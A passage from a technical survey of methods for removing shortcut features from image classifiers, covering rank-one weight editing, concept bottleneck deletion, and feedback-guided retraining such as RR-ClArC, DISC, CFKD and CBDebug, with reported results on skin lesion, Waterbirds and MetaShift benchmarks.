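Here C = KKᵀ, where the columns of K are the keys from other images, so C records which units are often active and which are active together. The vector C⁻¹k* determines which keys the edit affects, and the vector Λ determines how the output changes. For a purely linear layer, the condition W′k* = v* gives

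Λ = (v* − Wk*) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

The added matrix has rank one, so all its rows are multiples of a single vector. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) applies the same update to facts stored in a language model.

Suppose a layer has two input units, and other images activate the first more strongly than the second, so that C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The new key activates both equally, k* = (1, 1), which makes C⁻¹k* = (0.25, 1). The layer's output for the key (1, 0), which activates only the first unit, then changes 20% as much as its output for k*, and its output for (0, 1) changes 80% as much. Without C, both figures would be 50%. The formula reduces the side effects on common keys but does not eliminate them.

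Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021), in *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*, adapted this method to classifiers. They start with a pair of images, such as a car and a copy of the same picture with wooden wheels. The keys come from the altered image just before the chosen layer, and the values from the original image just after it. Real layers are not linear and a wheel covers several locations, so the researchers find Λ by optimisation:

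minimise over Λ: sum over locations of ‖v* − f(k*; W′)‖, with W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹d)ᵀ

where f is the layer's full computation and d is the main direction that the keys at those locations share. The edit uses no class labels, so it should also help with a scooter that has wooden wheels. Allowing changes of higher rank made it much less effective, probably because the network then overfitted to the few examples.

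### Snowy roads and the word "iPod"

In a first test, Santurkar and colleagues replaced the road in one photograph of a police van with a snow texture and edited an ImageNet classifier to map "snowy road" to "road". They tested the edited classifier on about 130 real photographs of snowy scenes from seven other classes, such as fire trucks and school buses. The edit reduced errors across several classes, while fine-tuning on the same example did not help.

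To check for side effects, they used the 246 ImageNet test images that contain snow. Accuracy on these fell from 92.27% to 91.05%, a net loss of three images. The average drop is small, but it could hide a larger loss in a class that depends on snow.

The second test concerned a spurious feature. CLIP classified household objects as iPods when they had a paper label reading "iPod" stuck on them. Santurkar and colleagues edited the model to treat the written word as a blank label, again using one pair of images. This corrected every such error on photographs of six kinds of object. Fine-tuning several layers corrected most of the errors, but the fine-tuned model associated the word with "teapot", the class of the training example, and recognised fewer real iPods. The test covered only one word, so it doesn't show whether the edited model would ignore other words on labels.

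### Editing many concepts

For a larger test, Santurkar and colleagues used segmentation models to find concepts such as grass and wheels in ImageNet and in Places, a collection of scenes. They changed the texture of each concept with style transfer, for example to snow, wood or graffiti. They made each edit with a few image pairs from one class and tested it on other images of that class and on other classes containing the same concept:

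errors corrected = (errors before − errors after) / errors before

An error counted only if the classifier had recognised the image before its texture changed. With just three pairs, editing often corrected more than 20% of the errors in the other classes, including errors with textures not used in the edit. Fine-tuning also worked for the class that supplied the examples, but in the other classes it typically caused more errors than it fixed.

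The method needs more data than just three pairs. The researchers chose the layer and other settings for each concept using 30% of the altered test images, including images from other classes. For the snow and "iPod" tests, they used settings based on this larger study. They rejected any setting that lowered overall accuracy by more than 0.25 percentage points. On ImageNet's 50,000 test images, that limit still allows 125 fewer correct predictions, which is more than the 50 images in any one class.

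Most of these edits also leave the original shortcut in place. Santurkar and colleagues found that the class "race car" depends on the road. If the classifier is edited to treat snow as road, it will recognise more cars on snow but may still fail on a car in a field. The "iPod" edit instead removes the influence of the irrelevant cue.

Accuracy on ordinary test images may not reveal other damage from an edit. *Edit at your own risk* (Brown, Godfrey and colleagues, 2023) found that edits tended to make models less robust in general, and that the size of the effect depended on the editing method and the layer edited.

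### Editing a cue from the training data

In *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) applied the method to learned artifacts, taking the key from an image with the artifact and the value from a cleaned copy. They argue that this is easier than adapting a network to something new, because a network that has learned a shortcut has already seen the artifact. If a network has never seen a snowy road, for example, C may not cover the new key's direction, so the formula can't properly protect other concepts.

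They also found that no single layer was always best to edit, whereas Santurkar and colleagues had got the best results near the output. The later method therefore chooses a layer before each round of editing by estimating how much an edit to each layer could reduce the difference between the predictions for the two images.

Yang and colleagues tested this on ISIC images in which only benign lesions had coloured patches. In ten images, they covered the patches with skin from elsewhere in the same image. The table shows accuracy, and the last two columns are for benign lesions only.

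| Correction | All images | Without patches | With patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.0% | 61.5% | 87.5% |
| Fine-tuning, 20 cleaned images | 80.5% | 53.0% | 64.5% |
| Editing the last layer | 79.5% | 60.0% | 64.5% |
| Editing the chosen layers | 80.0% | 61.0% | 62.5% |

The best edit reduced the gap between benign lesions with and without patches from 26 points to 1.5. It did so by removing the patch's advantage, not by making the network better at recognising benign lesions. The table doesn't include results for patches beside melanomas, where Nauta and colleagues found the dangerous error.

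Yang and colleagues also tested whether an edit works for other forms of the same cue. They trained a network to give a particular wrong answer whenever an image contained a logo, which could appear in any of five positions. They edited the network using one image with the logo in the bottom right corner. The rate at which the logo triggered the wrong answer fell from 99.7% to 6.4% in that position, and from over 99% to between 8.9% and 9.5% in three others. The edit also worked when the logo was fainter or stronger. This is good evidence that the edit generalises across positions and visibility, but rulers and surgical ink vary much more than copies of one logo.

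### Changing a concept's weight

Koh and colleagues point out that finding a direction that predicts a concept doesn't tell an editor how to change that concept alone. A bottleneck model makes this easier because each concept has its own weight. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, showed how to add a bottleneck to a trained network. They fit a CAV cᵢ for each concept, measure how far the network's features f(x) point along it, and train a linear model on the results:

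score for a class = sum over concepts i of wᵢ · (f(x) · cᵢ) / ‖cᵢ‖² + constant

The concept examples can come from a different dataset, and CLIP can produce a concept's direction from a phrase alone. The bottleneck may reduce performance. With eight medical concepts, the AUC fell from 0.963 to 0.947 on one skin dataset and from 0.821 to 0.736 on ISIC. A hybrid version recovers most of the loss by adding a second linear model that uses all the original features.

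To remove a shortcut, the editor sets that concept's weight for the affected class to zero. The class then tends to get lower scores than competing classes, so a variant scales up the class's remaining positive weights to restore their original total. If "dog" has a weight of 0.6 for "table" and two other concepts have 0.2 each, deleting "dog" and rescaling raises the other two to 0.5 each.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested this in ten scenarios from MetaShift, a collection of photographs grouped by context. In one, every training image of a table also contained a dog, but the test images of tables did not. The results table shows average accuracy. Fine-tuning used images similar to the test images, but the edits did not.

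| Model | Unedited | Weight deleted | Deleted and rescaled | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | 65.6% | 68.6% | 75.0% | 85.9% |
| Hybrid | 65.7% | 67.2% | 71.3% | 86.1% |

About two-thirds of the bottleneck's improvement came from rescaling. This makes sense because the test images of tables contain no dogs, so the "dog" weight should have had little effect on their scores. To show that the model had stopped relying on dogs, the test would also need pictures of dogs without tables. The hybrid improved less, probably because its second model still had access to information about the dog.

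The researchers then asked 30 machine-learning practitioners and researchers to choose which concepts to delete in nine scenarios. Participants saw the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for each class, but weren't told which feature was spurious. They deleted 3.65 concepts on average and took about 34 seconds per scenario. Accuracy rose from 62.0% to 71.9%, compared with 60.4% for random deletions and 74.0% for deletions chosen one at a time using the test data. All 30 participants improved average accuracy, but only eight improved it in every scenario.

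These participants did better than those in the study by Adebayo and colleagues, where explanations rarely led people to reject a defective network. But their task was easier, because they were looking for concepts to delete and the cue could appear in the list in plain words, such as "cat" for the class "keyboard". The accuracy figures cover only the class whose images had changed, so they wouldn't reveal new errors in other classes.

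### Rewriting a skin classifier's decision

In *Towards Trustable Skin Cancer Diagnosis via Rewriting Model's Decision*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2023) combined a bottleneck with a search for unknown artifacts. They used a variant of SpRAy to group relevance maps together with the images, and a person named the groups. On ISIC images from 2019 and 2020, this revealed dark corners, dark borders, rulers, hair and air pockets. They fitted a CAV for each artifact and for 12 medical concepts, and replaced the classifier's last layer with one that combines concept scores into logical rules.

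A user can then give an instruction such as "never focus on rulers". Despite the paper's title, the method follows this instruction by retraining the new last layer, not by directly changing weights. It minimises

prediction error + λ₁ · (size of the weights) + λ₂ · sum of (H · response)²

where the response is how strongly the output reacts to a concept score, and H is 1 for forbidden concepts and 0 for the rest.

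Yan and colleagues built five sets of skin images for testing. In each training set, all images of one class had a particular artifact, but that link did not hold in the test images. The table shows accuracy over both classes.

| Artifact and class | Original network | Concept scores, no instruction | With instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark corners, melanoma | 60.9% | 59.4% | 83.2% |
| Dark borders, benign | 72.1% | 73.4% | 75.9% |
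| Rulers, benign | 77.9% | 77.9% | 80.4% |
| Hair, benign | 64.3% | 64.3% | 74.9% |
| Air pockets, melanoma | 60.6% | 60.4% | 62.2% |

Translating the features into concepts did not by itself remove the shortcuts. The instruction helped most with dark corners, where accuracy on melanomas rose from 23.5% to 85.0%. The gain for rulers was smaller than the variation between runs.

In a separate test, telling a classifier to ignore "dark skin" raised its AUC on the darkest skin types from 0.579 to 0.600. This gain was also small relative to the variation between runs, and the AUC was still higher on the lightest skin types, at 0.653.

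On the dark-corner images, Yan and colleagues also tried deleting the concept's weight and rescaling the others. Accuracy was 57.2% with a linear last layer and 54.9% with the logic layer, both below the original 60.9%. They explain that the edit also harmed the benign class. The accuracy figures in the earlier user study could not have shown this side effect. Retraining with the instruction also failed with a linear layer (47.1%) but reached 83.1% with a small neural network.

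After a concept is deleted, the remaining scores can still contain information about it. If the CAVs for "dog" and "fur" overlap, for example, a dog still raises the "fur" score. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) found that deletion alone can lower worst-group accuracy, and that ordinary retraining can make the classifier rely on the background again through other concepts.

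### Newer models

Most of this evidence comes from older types of network. Even the 2026 study by Yang and colleagues used ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B4, which date from 2015 and 2019. *Learning Where to Edit Vision Transformers* (2024) notes that little research has been done on editing vision models. It judges an edit by whether the edit corrects the model's prediction for the chosen image, carries over to similar images and leaves predictions for unrelated images unchanged.

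Recent work on CLIP's problem with written labels switches off parts of the network instead of rewriting a layer. *Dyslexify* (2025) identifies the attention heads that pass on information about text and disables them. Because this targets text in general rather than one word, it could also interfere with tasks that require reading. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) also mutes a fixed set of heads, but cautions that this is a static defence against a static type of attack. It describes a variant that mutes a head only when its output is stronger than is usual for a clean image.

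*Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) argues that existing methods offer limited ways to find and remove the links that large vision-language models learn between objects and backgrounds. *Keel* (2026) shows that direct weight edits can change the behaviour of a vision-language model with 0.8 billion parameters, but the edits were meant to stop its answers from ending in loops, not to remove a shortcut.

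## How can people's feedback on concepts guide retraining?

Deleting a concept stops a classifier from using it directly, but doesn't give the classifier better evidence to use. Retraining can, if people's feedback changes what the training favours. In explanatory interactive learning, a person looks at explanations of a network's predictions and marks the evidence it shouldn't use. Further training then penalises the network for relying on that evidence. The first methods of this kind used feedback on pixels, and later ones use feedback on concepts.

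### Penalties on marked pixels

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, add a penalty to the usual training loss:

loss = prediction error + λ · sum over images n and pixels d of A(n, d) · g(n, d)²

A(n, d) is 1 if a person has marked pixel d of image n as irrelevant, and 0 otherwise. The gradient g(n, d) is the derivative of the sum of the log class probabilities with respect to that pixel, so it measures how strongly the probabilities respond to a small change in the pixel. An image without marks adds nothing to the penalty, so a developer doesn't have to mark every image. The full loss also has a standard term that discourages large weights.

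To test the method, Ross and colleagues put a grey square in a random corner of each image of a handwritten digit. The shade of the square revealed the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. A network that was right 96% of the time on ordinary digits reached only 55% on these test images. With the square marked in every training image, accuracy returned to its normal level.

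Marking a small share of the images may be enough to change what a network learns. In a test on tiny artificial images where either of two rules gave the right answer, the network always learned the same rule without marks. Marking about 1,000 images, or 5% of the data, made it switch to the other rule. When every training batch included marked images, 50 were enough.

Validation accuracy is a poor guide for choosing the penalty weight λ, because the validation images usually contain the same shortcut. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising λ until the penalty is about as large as the prediction error.

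They also propose a version that doesn't need people to mark pixels. It trains a network, marks the pixels with the largest gradients, and trains another network that has to avoid relying on them. After several rounds, an expert chooses the network with the most sensible explanations. On the digits, the second network already did as well as one trained without the squares, but some later networks started using the squares again.

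In *Interpretations are Useful* (2019), Rieger, Singh and colleagues replaced the gradient with a method that splits the class score into the contributions of a chosen group of pixels and of everything else. They used it to penalise any contribution from the coloured patches beside benign lesions in ISIC. The table gives AUCs.

| Training | Test images without patches | All test images |
|---|---|---|
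| Standard | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Standard, without the patch images | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Contribution penalty | 0.89 | 0.94 |

The contribution penalty did best, but only slightly better than leaving out the images with patches. The gradient penalty made the classifier worse, possibly because memory limits forced the researchers to use small batches and a low learning rate. The test set had no malignant lesions with patches, so the results don't show whether the penalty prevents the error that Nauta and colleagues found, in which a patch leads a classifier to label a cancer benign.

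Rieger and colleagues found the patches automatically by dividing each image into regions and selecting those whose colour differed clearly from typical white skin. This saves a lot of work compared with drawing the patches by hand, but the rule could mistake darker skin for a patch.

### When a cue has no place of its own

A pixel mask works when the cue and the object are in different places. If the cue is the colour of the object, any mask that covers the cue also covers the object. If the cue is the brightness of the whole image, the mask has to cover everything, and the penalty discourages the network from responding to the image at all.

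Rieger and colleagues demonstrated this with two sets of digit images. One had the grey squares described above. In the other, each digit had its own colour in the training set, and the colours were inverted in the test set.

| Cue | Standard training | Gradient penalty | Contribution penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey square in a corner | 60.1% | 99.0% | 97.2% |
| Colour of the digit | 0.2% | 0.2% | 31.0% |

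Both penalties largely fixed the problem with the square, but the gradient penalty did not help with colour. The other penalty partly worked on colour because the researchers applied it only to the contributions of individual pixels, which have a colour but no shape. This required knowing that colour was the problem and finding a way to separate it from shape, which would be harder for skin lesions.

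In *Right for the Right Concept*, Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2020) applied the feedback to concepts instead of pixels. They built CLEVR-Hans3, a dataset of computer-generated scenes in three classes. Scenes in the first class contain a large cube and a large cylinder, and the cube is always grey in the training images but can have any colour in the test images. The second class has a small sphere that is always metal in training, and the third class has no shortcut.

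The network already looks at the right object, the cube, but mistakenly relies on its colour, so a mask that directs it to the cube doesn't fix the problem. Stammer and colleagues therefore used a network with two parts. The first turns the image into a table that lists each object's size, shape, material, colour and position, and the second predicts the class from that table. A user can mark entries in the table as relevant or irrelevant, and a penalty pushes the second part to follow those marks. The results below include CLEVR-Hans7, a version with seven classes, four of which have shortcuts.

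| Network and feedback | CLEVR-Hans3 | CLEVR-Hans7 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, none | 70.3% | 84.5% |
| Ordinary network, pixel masks | 70.8% | 89.3% |
| Two-part network, none | 81.7% | 91.0% |
| Two-part network, concepts | 91.3% | 95.0% |

Pixel masks hardly helped on CLEVR-Hans3 but added almost five points on CLEVR-Hans7. On CLEVR-Hans3, over half of the total improvement came from switching to the two-part network, before anyone gave feedback. The researchers trained the first part on scenes with labelled objects, which would be expensive to collect for real photographs. They also simulated the user by supplying the true rules for each class.

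People can also give concept feedback as a general rule instead of correcting images one at a time. With the single rule "never use grey", accuracy rose from 53.0% to 83.5% on the first class, but only from 81.7% to 83.3% over all three classes. The classes are the same size, so average accuracy on the other two must have fallen from about 96% to 83%. A rule that fixes one class can therefore make accuracy on others much worse, although the results varied considerably between runs.

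### Penalising a direction in a hidden layer

The two-part network needs a list of concepts built into it. Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues, in *From Hope to Safety*, apply the same idea to ordinary networks by using a CAV. Their method, RR-ClArC (right reason class artifact compensation), fine-tunes the network with an extra loss for each image:

penalty = (∇h(a) · v)²

Here a is the image's activation in a chosen layer, h is the class score computed from a, and v is the artifact's CAV. The penalty pushes the product inside the brackets, whose sign is used to compute the TCAV score, toward zero. The layers up to the CAV's layer stay frozen because the artifact's direction could otherwise change during training.

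The earlier two-unit example shows how this differs from projection. The core feature of melanoma had the direction (1, 0), and the ruler had the direction (0.6, 0.8). Suppose the melanoma score has the gradient (1, 0.5). A unit step in the ruler's direction then raises the score by 0.6 + 0.4 = 1. Fine-tuning could change the gradient to (1, −0.75), which reduces the ruler's effect to 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 and leaves the core feature's effect at 1, whereas projection also weakened the core feature.

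Dreyer and colleagues tested four cues. They brightened hand X-rays, hid a message in the lowest bits of skin images' pixel values, and added a timestamp to ImageNet photographs. The fourth cue was already in CelebA, where people with visible collars tend not to be blond. The table shows VGG-16's accuracy on images with each cue.

| Correction | Brightness | Hidden message | Timestamp | Collar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
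| None | 49.8% | 34.9% | 43.5% | 82.8% |
| Pixel masks | 49.8% | 42.8% | 49.6% | 91.2% |
| Projection | 77.4% | 49.0% | 62.6% | 60.8% |
| Adding the artifact in training | 69.0% | 49.5% | 60.9% | 90.4% |
| RR-ClArC | 77.7% | 57.0% | 62.6% | 92.6% |

The masks for brightness covered the whole image and had no effect. For the fourth row, the researchers moved every activation toward the artifact during fine-tuning, so that the artifact no longer helped predict the class. RR-ClArC did best or tied for best on all four cues, though its lead over the next-best method was sometimes tiny.

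For VGG-16, RR-ClArC lowered accuracy on clean images by at most about two points. Accuracy fell more for some other networks. EfficientNet-B0 lost 5.5 points on clean skin images and 4.6 on CelebA, probably because the CAVs overlapped with useful features.

The penalty can also apply to only one class. A timestamp is irrelevant to "tench", but its digits resemble evidence for "digital clock". Projection and adding the artifact during training both reduced accuracy on "digital clock" and similar classes. RR-ClArC did not reduce accuracy on these classes when it penalised only the score for "tench". Limiting the penalty to one class could also avoid some of the damage that the "never use grey" rule caused.

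The only feedback the method needs is a set of images labelled as having the artifact or not. It increased training time by about 20%, compared with 73% for pixel masks. But it depends on an accurate concept activation vector (CAV), and it recovered less accuracy when the CAV came from the usual classifier weights than when it was pattern-based.

### Mixing in concept images

Instead of adding a penalty, other methods change the training images so that the cue no longer predicts the label. In *Discover and Cure*, Wu, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) do this with DISC, which looks for concepts whose influence differs between subsets of the data. A bed, for example, may help a network recognise cats in indoor photographs but not in outdoor ones, while whiskers should help in both.

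DISC starts with a bank of 224 concepts. An image generator produces 200 pictures of each, and the method fits a CAV to them. DISC then groups the training images within each class by their features and predictions. It combines one group from each class to form an "environment", and calculates how training on that environment alone would change the weights of the last layer. The concept's influence is the part of this change that points along its CAV, for the class it favours most:

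sensitivity of a concept = variance of its influence across environments

If "bed" has influences of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2 in three environments, the variance is about 0.13. If "whiskers" has influences of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6, its variance is about 0.007. DISC therefore treats "bed" as the more likely shortcut. It blends pictures of beds into the dog images without changing their labels, so that beds stop being evidence for cats. It repeats the calculation throughout training because the network may switch to other cues. When the researchers did the calculation only once, the network's reliance on other concepts sometimes increased.

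A concept's influence can vary without the concept being spurious. Webbed feet, for example, are a core feature of many waterbirds but are hidden under water in some photographs. The method also can't detect a spurious cue that never varies, such as a bed that appears in every cat picture.

| Dataset and measure | Standard training | Group DRO | DISC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaShift, worst group | 62.1% | 66.0% | 73.5% |
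| Waterbirds, worst group | 63.7% | 90.6% | 88.7% |
| ISIC trap sets, AUC | 0.364 | 0.364 | 0.551 |

On Waterbirds, Wu and colleagues also gave the minority groups more weight, so DISC needed group labels there. On the trap sets of Bissoto and colleagues, DISC improved the AUC considerably, but only to 0.551, which is close to chance.

The bank doesn't have to contain the exact cue. It had no concept for rulers, but the three most sensitive concepts for skin images were "stripes", "dotted" and "stained", which resembled rulers, gel bubbles and ink. When the researchers removed "bamboo" and "forest" from the bank for Waterbirds, "canopy", "ground" and "plant" took their place, and worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.9 points.

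DISC needs little human input. People choose which concept categories to include for each dataset, mainly to avoid unrealistic images, and the method selects the concepts itself. This saves work, but nobody checks whether a selected concept is really irrelevant.

### Judging edited images

Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) uses feedback on images instead of concept names. An image generator edits a training image until the classifier's prediction changes. A "teacher", who can be a person, decides whether the edit changed the feature that defines the class. If it didn't, the edited image is added to the training data with its original label.

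Suppose a classifier associates blond hair with women. The generator edits a picture of a blond woman until the classifier predicts "not blond", and the result is a blond man. The hair is still blond, so the teacher labels the picture "blond", and it is added to the training data with that label. Delzer and Bender explain that this helps because such images tend to fall into the rare groups, while edits that do change the hair colour usually land in groups that are already large.

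*Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (2023) describes an early version that had a web page with buttons for the teacher's answers. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on five datasets. The table shows accuracy averaged equally over the four groups, which is a less strict measure than worst-group accuracy.

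| Task | Spurious feature | Original | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | Brightness of the background | 51.1% | 94.5% |
| Smiling | Copyright tag | 51.3% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair | Gender | 72.7% | 79.1% |
| Cancer in tissue images | Hospital | 55.3% | 78.7% |
| Type of ovarian follicle in rats | Size of the follicle | 65.9% | 83.9% |

The follicle data came from a real toxicity test. The layers of cells around the egg define a follicle's type, but follicles with more layers tend to be larger. A pixel mask couldn't separate a follicle's size from the follicle itself, but a biologist can easily say whether an edited picture has gained a layer of cells.

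CFKD can work even when a group has no training images, because the generator creates them. The teacher also doesn't have to name the shortcut in advance. In these respects, CFKD suits unknown cues better than a method that starts with masks or a CAV.

However, the teacher in most of these experiments was a second network trained on data without the artificial correlation. A developer who had such a network could use it instead of the defective one. People acted as teachers only for the artificial squares, and with a weaker correlation. Their feedback clearly improved the classifier, though not as much as the second network's did. With random answers, the classifier did no better than chance, so the improvement came from the feedback and not just the extra images.

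The correction also depends on the quality of the generator. On the tissue images, three other generators left accuracy between 48.4% and 55.3%, no better than before the correction. If a generator can't produce realistic changes to the core feature or the cue, the teacher can't give useful feedback.

Bender and colleagues decide when to stop using the share of edited validation images in which the teacher agrees that the core feature changed. Unlike ordinary validation accuracy, this measure doesn't reward a network for using the shortcut. But every round requires new judgements, which is impractical for thousands of images. A 2026 follow-up, *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, proposes an automated teacher based on clusters prepared in advance.

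### Turning deleted concepts into training weights

Deleting a concept from a bottleneck model can leave the same information in the remaining concepts. Enouen and Galhotra address this with CBDebug, a three-step method that uses the deleted concepts to choose which images to weight more heavily in retraining.

First, it scores every training image for each concept the user deleted, such as "beach" or "forest". These scores replace the group labels that other methods need, so nobody has to label individual images.

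Second, CBDebug weights the images to weaken the link between the deleted concepts and the class. It makes a copy of the data in which the class labels are shuffled, so that "beach" no longer predicts "waterbird". It then trains a small classifier to tell the shuffled data from the original. If η is the estimated probability that an image's combination of label and concept scores came from the shuffled data, the image's weight is

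u = η / (1 − η)

A waterbird in a forest is rare in the original data but more common after shuffling, so it might have an η of 0.8 and a weight of 4. A waterbird on a beach might have an η of 0.3 and a weight of about 0.43. This procedure, called permutation weighting, works directly with continuous scores for many concepts, whereas Group DRO needs separate groups.

For one user's feedback on Waterbirds, the average weights were:

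| Group | Training images | Average weight | Weight for full independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 7.1 | 14.7 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The last column, calculated from the group sizes, shows the weights that would make bird and background independent. CBDebug's weights went only about halfway, raising the effective share of waterbirds that appear on land from 5% to 39%, compared with 74% for full independence. Some of the link remains because the concept scores measure the background imperfectly.

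Third, CBDebug alters images, mostly those with low weights, because these fit the shortcut. For a bottleneck with text concepts, it blends each image with a generated picture of a deleted concept, which makes up 25% of the result. For example, it might blend bamboo into a photo of a waterbird on a lake and keep the photo's label. This adds variety that weighting can't, since a large weight on 56 images only repeats those images. But the method picks the deleted concept at random, so it could also add more water to the waterbird photo, which would strengthen the shortcut.

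### What happened with real users

Enouen and Galhotra asked six computer science graduate students to delete concepts from two kinds of model. The first, the post-hoc bottleneck of Yuksekgonul and colleagues, uses concepts expressed in words. The second, PIP-Net, uses prototype parts, which are typical image patches that it learns from the training data. The students saw the ten patches that best matched each part. The table shows worst-group accuracy, with the standard deviation after each value.

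| Correction | Waterbirds, post-hoc | Waterbirds, PIP-Net | MetaShift, post-hoc | MetaShift, PIP-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8% ± 3.0 | 71.9% ± 2.7 | 84.5% ± 2.2 | 52.4% ± 2.0 |
| Deletion only | 13.9% ± 15.8 | 74.4% ± 2.2 | 73.9% ± 15.0 | 55.0% ± 2.6 |
| Deletion and plain retraining | 33.2% ± 6.4 | 72.5% ± 1.0 | 84.4% ± 2.7 | 53.3% ± 2.1 |
| Weighting only | 55.6% ± 15.2 | 74.2% ± 4.8 | 87.3% ± 1.8 | 56.1% ± 1.3 |
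| Altered images only | 25.9% ± 11.4 | 75.5% ± 2.9 | 86.3% ± 4.5 | 55.6% ± 3.3 |
| CBDebug | 51.9% ± 16.2 | 79.4% ± 4.3 | 89.3% ± 1.3 | 57.3% ± 3.1 |

Deleting concepts hurt the post-hoc bottleneck but slightly helped PIP-Net. The researchers suggest this is because the bottleneck used only about 10 to 30 concepts, compared with 100 to 200 for PIP-Net, so it had fewer others to rely on. After plain retraining, the bottleneck's most important concepts for Waterbirds included "water" and "bamboo", which had replaced deleted background concepts. After CBDebug, the top concepts described the birds.

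CBDebug had the highest average in three of the four tests. In the fourth, the post-hoc bottleneck on Waterbirds, weighting alone did slightly better, but CBDebug's results varied by 16 points between sessions, and the difference is far too small to tell which method is better. Even a worst-group accuracy of 51.9% means that the model misclassifies almost half of that group.

ProtoPDebug, an earlier method for prototype parts, penalises a network for responding to patches that users have marked as irrelevant. It did not improve PIP-Net on either dataset (71.6% on Waterbirds and 52.4% on MetaShift). Learning from Failure, which uses no human feedback, reached 75.4% and 56.0%. On this evidence, the students' feedback with CBDebug added at most about four points over an automatic correction.

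The students agreed on 97.9% of PIP-Net's parts for Waterbirds and 82.4% for MetaShift, but on only 51.4% and 44.8% of the post-hoc concepts. Some words in the concept bank, such as "muzzle", "whiteness" and "fluorescent", could describe an animal or its surroundings. The lower agreement is still surprising, because a word such as "beach" seems clearer than ten image patches. The students' disagreement means that differences between users may explain some of the variation in the results.

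The students also had help that a real auditor might not have. The instructions explained shortcut learning with the example of a classifier that recognises wolves by snow, and the researchers had deliberately put background words into the concept bank. The students only had to pick a cue from a list, as in the user study by Yuksekgonul and colleagues.

### A language model as the judge

For the post-hoc bottleneck, Enouen and Galhotra also replaced the students with GPT-3.5, an old language model. They gave it a one-sentence description of the task and asked it whether each concept was spurious.

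| Correction | Waterbirds, worst group | MetaShift, worst group | CelebA, worst group | ISIC trap sets, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8% | 84.5% | 8.7% | 0.393 |
| Deletion only | 2.5% | 79.6% | 6.5% | 0.417 |
| Deletion and plain retraining | 38.0% | 83.0% | 22.2% | 0.377 |
| Weighting only | 61.9% | 84.1% | 53.3% | 0.526 |
| CBDebug | 58.3% | 87.5% | 51.3% | 0.580 |

GPT-3.5 deleted more concepts than the students did, and the corrected models performed about as well. This suggests that human judgement isn't essential when the concepts have simple names and the task is familiar. On CelebA, average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%, so part of the worst group's gain came with lower accuracy on other faces. On ISIC, the AUC of 0.580 had a standard deviation of 0.116, so some runs may have been no better than guessing.

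CBDebug deletes a concept for all classes at once, so unlike RR-ClArC, it can't follow an instruction such as "ignore digits when recognising fish, but use them for clocks".

### Fine-tuning vision transformers

*Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (2026) applies concept guidance to vision transformers, which resisted several of the corrections Pahde and colleagues tried. It uses relevance maps during fine-tuning, with separate loss terms for the concepts and for the rest of the image. The researchers fine-tuned networks on some ImageNet classes and tested them on both those classes and others. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points.

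| Test images | Classes used in fine-tuning | Other classes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | +0.38 | +0.35 |
| ImageNet-A, photographs that are hard to classify | +7.31 | +7.98 |
| ObjectNet, objects in unusual positions and places | +6.06 | +6.49 |
| ImageNet-R, art and other renditions | +4.45 | +2.52 |
| Sketches | +2.38 | +0.83 |

The gains on hard photographs and unusual scenes were just as large for classes left out of the fine-tuning, so a developer may not need to provide guidance for every class. But these test sets differ from ordinary photographs in many ways, so the gains don't show which shortcuts the networks stopped using.

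### What each method asks of people

| Method | Feedback needed | Who gave it in the main experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Right for the right reasons | A mask for each marked image | Researchers who knew where the cue was |
| Concept feedback on CLEVR-Hans | Relevant or forbidden attributes | A simulated user |
| RR-ClArC | Artifact labels for example images | Researchers who had added most of the artifacts |
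| DISC | A choice of concept categories | Researchers |
| CFKD | A yes-or-no judgement of each edited image | Mostly a second network |
| CBDebug | A yes-or-no judgement of each concept | Six students or GPT-3.5 |

CBDebug needs the fewest judgements, as few as 10 to 30 for a post-hoc bottleneck. CFKD may need one for every training image in every round. But a wrong answer in CFKD mislabels or discards only one image, whereas wrongly deleting a concept affects every image that contains it. Someone who knows little about skin might delete "blue-white veil", a real sign of melanoma, because it sounds like an artifact.

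Different kinds of feedback also require different expertise. A biologist can judge an edited follicle without knowing how the network works, and a technician can label images with rulers without being able to diagnose melanoma. But deciding whether a colour pattern is a legitimate reason for a diagnosis requires a dermatologist. In the ISIC test of CBDebug, GPT-3.5 made those decisions, so it is unclear how much a dermatologist's feedback would have improved the result.

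## How can one tell whether a correction worked?

Researchers have judged most of the corrections described so far by accuracy on one or two special test sets. Steinmann and colleagues note that these tests show whether a model avoids a known shortcut, but not whether it now uses features that matter for the task. The four common measures can all make a failed correction look successful.

### What the common measures miss

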